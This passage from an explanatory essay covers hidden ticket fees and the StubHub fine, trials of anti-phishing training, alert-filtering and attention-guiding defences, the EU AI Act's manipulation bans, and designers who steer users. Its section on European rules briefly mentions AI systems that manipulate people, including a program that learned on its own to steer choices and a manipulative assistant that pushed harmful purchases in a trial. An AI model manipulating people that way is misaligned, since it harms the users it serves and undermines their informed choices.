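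Britain banned the practice in April 2025. In June 2026 the CMA, the British competition and consumer regulator, fined StubHub's UK business £889,200 and ordered it to refund just over £590,000 to 51,350 customers. The business had admitted that it broke the law from April to December 2025.

These figures give a rough idea of how strongly the ban deters companies. If the refunds equalled what the company gained by hiding its fees, then getting caught cost it about £1.48 million, and hiding the fees would pay only if the chance of getting caught were below 40 percent. The fine included a 40 percent discount for settling. Without the discount, the chance would have to be below about 28 percent.

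The FTC (2026) has begun work on a possible fee rule for rental housing, and the FTC's *Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees in Online Food Delivery Services* (2026) asks for comments on another. New York City has adopted its own rule for hotels. Mahoney, in *NYC hotel junk fee crackdown will save millions*, estimates that the rule will save consumers between $46.4 million and $67.4 million in 2026, counting only the value of the time they would have spent searching.

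Disclosing fees does not lower them. Shearer (2026) argues in *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events* that ticket sites still charge too much because buyers have few alternatives, and wants regulators to treat excessive service charges as an unfair practice. Sellers can also use methods that a rule requiring them to show the total price doesn't cover. Backman (2026) reports in *StubHub ticket pricing raises questions about fairness and what concertgoers really pay* that when NBC News asked nine volunteers to order the same ticket, they saw different prices. A shopper may therefore know the full price without knowing that someone else was offered a lower one.

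### Does anti-phishing training work?

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. The researchers randomly divided the employees into five groups and sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. The groups saw different things after clicking, and one group received no training.

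The training made little difference. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course were about as likely to fall for the emails as those who had not. The lessons shown after a click reduced the failure rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points, according to Witts's report of the researchers' conference talk in *Phishing Training Falls Short*.

Training that lowers the click rate on phishing emails by 1.7 percentage points would barely slow down an intruder who needs only one password. Suppose 10 percent of untrained employees and 8.3 percent of trained ones would click on a certain email. If the intruder sends it to 20 people who decide independently, training lowers the chance that at least one clicks from 88 to 82 percent.

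The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. Fewer than 2 percent of employees clicked on a request to update an Outlook password, but about 31 percent clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. A criminal can try several messages and reuse the one that works best, so the average click rate across all the emails understates the danger.

The results were weak partly because people hardly looked at the lessons (Dameff and Mirian, 2025, *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*). Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to fail later tests, but they had chosen to finish it, so they may already have been more careful than others.

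A second large trial reached a similar result. *Does Phishing Training Work?* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) compared types of training among about 4,000 people at a financial technology company. The later, full version of the study covered 12,511 people and found that training had no significant effect on clicks or on reports of suspicious emails. Click rates were 7 percent for phishing emails that were easy to spot and 15 percent for those that were hard to spot.

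Other studies have found larger benefits. In a 2009 trial by Ponnurangam Kumaraguru and colleagues with 515 people at Carnegie Mellon University, those who had received training were still better at avoiding fraudulent emails 28 days later. They were no less willing to click on links in genuine messages, which suggests that the training did not simply make them avoid links in all emails.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reviews a 2017 study by Jensen and colleagues that compared teaching people rules for spotting phishing with teaching them mindfulness, which meant pausing to think about what a message was asking them to do. Ten days later, the researchers sent a fake request for university passwords. People who had learned mindfulness were less likely to fall for it than those who had learned rules or had received no training.

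Both of these trials followed people for only weeks, so some of the benefit may have worn off later. The content of the lesson may also matter less than the reminder. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a large workplace study, tested the parts of the usual exercise separately and found that the benefit came from regular reminders of the threat. Few employees read the lessons. Rewards did not improve employees' behaviour, and delaying the lesson until they had more time worked about as well as showing it immediately. The researchers concluded that phishing exploits a lack of attention more than a lack of knowledge.

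### Too many alerts

Huang (2022), in *AI-Powered System-Scientific Defense for High-Confidence Cyber-Physical Systems*, similarly distinguishes acquired human weaknesses from innate ones, such as limited attention. Short-term training can reduce only the acquired weaknesses. For innate ones, the designer has to change the system around the person.

Linan Huang and Quanyan Zhu studied an attacker who exploits limited attention by hiding a real attack among many feints, which are harmless attacks meant to set off alerts. The human operator has to decide which alerts are real, but each new alert interrupts work on the last one, and unfinished work adds stress. Their model uses the Yerkes–Dodson law, a finding from psychology that people perform best under moderate pressure.

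The defender responds by preventing some alerts from interrupting the operator. In a simplified example, an operator needs ten uninterrupted minutes to judge an alert correctly, and a new one arrives every five minutes. If the system shows every alert, the operator never finishes judging any of them and always misses the real attack. If it holds back every second alert, the operator has time to judge the other half correctly, which gives a 50 percent chance of discovering a real attack that is equally likely to be any of the alerts.

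Huang and Zhu's system learns by trial and error which alerts to play down, using each alert's category and the operator's workload, so it can adapt to different operators. In their simulations, the system reduced the risk from such attacks by up to 20 percent compared with showing every alert.

An attacker could exploit a fixed rule for holding back alerts. If the system always held back the second alert in each pair, an attacker who knew this would send the real attack second. In the simplified example, the defender could prevent this by choosing at random which of the two alerts to show. The attacker could still trigger alerts more often, and at one a minute the operator would have time for only one in ten.

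Huang and Zhu also tried to guide the attention of people reading email. Their system, ADVERT, uses an eye tracker to follow which part of an email a person is looking at, such as the sender's address, a link or the main text. When the person's attention drops too low, the system adds a visual aid, such as highlighting. One learning program picks the aid that best restores attention. A slower one adjusts settings, such as the attention level that triggers an aid, to help the person judge emails better.

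In a case study using data from experiments at New York University, the visual aids raised phishing recognition accuracy from 74.6 percent to at least 86 percent. Adjusting the settings raised it to 91.5 percent within three rounds and 93.7 percent within 50. These gains look much larger than those from workplace training, but the conditions were easier. People asked to judge emails in a laboratory already suspect that some are fake, while a nurse reading an email about vacation policy between patients may not.

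### European rules on manipulation

Article 5(1) of the European Union's AI Act contains two bans on some kinds of manipulation. They have applied since 2 February 2025 to anyone who supplies or uses an AI system in the EU.

| Condition | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a weakness due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
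| Effect on behaviour | Seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently | Materially distorts their behaviour |
| Harm | Causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to |

Both bans apply to systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if nobody intended it. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the first ban can also cover a system that learns manipulative techniques on its own. That could include programs like Dezfouli and colleagues' manipulator, which found ways to steer people without anyone specifying a bias to exploit. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

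In the guidelines' examples, the first ban would cover a chatbot that imitates a friend or relative to defraud someone, and the second would cover a toy that encourages children to attempt increasingly dangerous challenges. Persuasion remains legal if its aims are disclosed and people can still decide for themselves.

The second ban does not require deception. A truthful offer of a ruinous loan could break it if an AI system targeted people because they were in financial trouble. But the ban covers only weaknesses with one of the listed causes. Base-rate neglect is common among people of every age and income, so neither ban would normally apply to a company that exploited it unless the company used a manipulative or deceptive technique.

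Many of the effects in this subject are also too small for these bans, which depend on how badly the victim was harmed, not how much the manipulator gained. StubHub's British customers will receive an average refund of about £10 per transaction, which hardly looks like significant harm to any one of them. The Act does allow for harm that builds up over time, but a system that would be banned for taking a large sum from a few victims might escape if it took the same total from a million people.

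Under the first ban, an authority must also show that the system changed people's decisions. A randomised trial can establish this for a group but usually not for an individual. In Sabour and colleagues' trial, nearly half of those who switched to a harmful purchase after talking to the manipulative assistant might have done so anyway, judging by the results with the neutral assistant. The Act's wording covers groups as well as individuals, which makes trial evidence more useful.

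Authorities in each member state enforce the bans. Since August 2025 they have been able to impose fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Several countries missed that month's deadline for naming their authorities. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act was mainly about delaying the rules for high-risk systems and left the wording of these two bans unchanged.

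Other EU laws cover manipulation whether or not it involves AI. The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users, even if they cause no significant harm. This ban excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. The Commission's work programme scheduled a proposal for a further law, the Digital Fairness Act, for the last quarter of 2026. The Act would address problems such as misleading interfaces and addictive design, but the European Parliament and the member states would have to agree on the text before it could protect anyone.

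### Helping one person and misleading another

A protection designed for one bias can make another worse. In the earlier example, 2 percent of messages are frauds, and a warning sign appears in 80 percent of frauds and 10 percent of honest messages. Without any check for this sign, people who know the 2 percent rate answer every message and earn $4,000 per 100 messages. A platform could check for the sign and show people the result, or it could add a second, independent check that is equally accurate and show both results together.

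| Person | No check | One check | Two checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | $4,000 | $4,230 | $4,527 |
| Confirmation bias | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,527 |
| Base-rate neglect | $4,000 | $0 | $3,933 |

With one check, the person with confirmation bias still answers everything and the person who neglects base rates still answers nothing. With two checks, the person with confirmation bias does as well as someone who follows Bayes' rule. The person who neglects base rates starts answering again, but only messages that pass both checks, which seem about 5 percent likely to be frauds.

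The platform could instead state the probability, for example that about one in seven messages with this warning is a fraud. A person who neglects base rates but accepts the stated figure would then answer every message that had no warning. With only one check, though, the person with confirmation bias would still move only halfway to the stated figure and answer every message, with or without a warning. Combining two checks with a stated probability would help both people, as long as they believed the numbers.

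Training may also backfire. Ho and colleagues found that employees who had completed more lessons of some types were more likely to fail later tests. The lessons may have given people false confidence, or the least careful employees may have received more lessons because they clicked more often.

Users may have different biases, so a protection that helps on average may still harm some of them. In the example, if half the users neglected base rates and the other half followed Bayes' rule, two checks would raise average earnings from $4,000 to $4,230, but those who neglect base rates would earn slightly less than with no check. One check would reduce the average to $2,115, but it would look like a success in a trial that counted only frauds, because users would answer 90 percent fewer of them.

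### What if the designer is the manipulator?

Anyone with the power to protect people from manipulation can also use that power to manipulate them. StubHub designed the pages where customers compared prices, and it earned more when prices were hard to compare. The FTC alleges that it publicly supported the rule on displaying full prices while privately planning to comply late.

Well-meaning designers use some of the same methods. An employer that sends fake phishing emails deceives its staff, and a security system that holds back alerts hides information from its operator. Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making* describes how the British government tested eight versions of a web page on more than a million people who had just renewed their vehicle tax. The original page invited people to join the organ donor register, and 2.3 percent did. The most effective version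 also asked whether they would accept a transplant if they needed one, and 3.2 percent joined.

That question was truthful, visible and easy to ignore. But a company could use the same method to sell something its customers would regret buying. As Deceptive Design points out, a business that tests many versions of a page is likely to adopt the most profitable one, whether or not its users understand what they are agreeing to.

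Designers often can't avoid influencing people, because every form has to start in some state. In a Chilean study of more than 70,000 people, turning cookie tracking off by default, instead of on, increased the share who rejected it by 86 percentage points. Designers therefore have to justify the default by what users would want if they thought about it.

One safeguard is to prevent anyone who profits from people's mistakes from setting the rules. A regulator has less to gain from hidden ticket fees than a ticket site does, although a government may have its own reasons to steer people. Publishing the tests would help outsiders judge them, especially if the results showed what happened to people as well as how many clicked.

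Another option is to make people choose for themselves. Some European countries presume that adults agree to donate their organs unless they opt out, and their official consent rates range from about 86 to almost 100 percent. But the economist Richard Thaler found that hospital staff usually ask the family anyway, and that the presumed consent then often has little effect because nobody knows what the person wanted. He preferred to ask everyone for an explicit decision when they renew their driving licence. This gives the designer's own preference less influence, but it requires some attention from everyone, so designers can only use it for a few important decisions.
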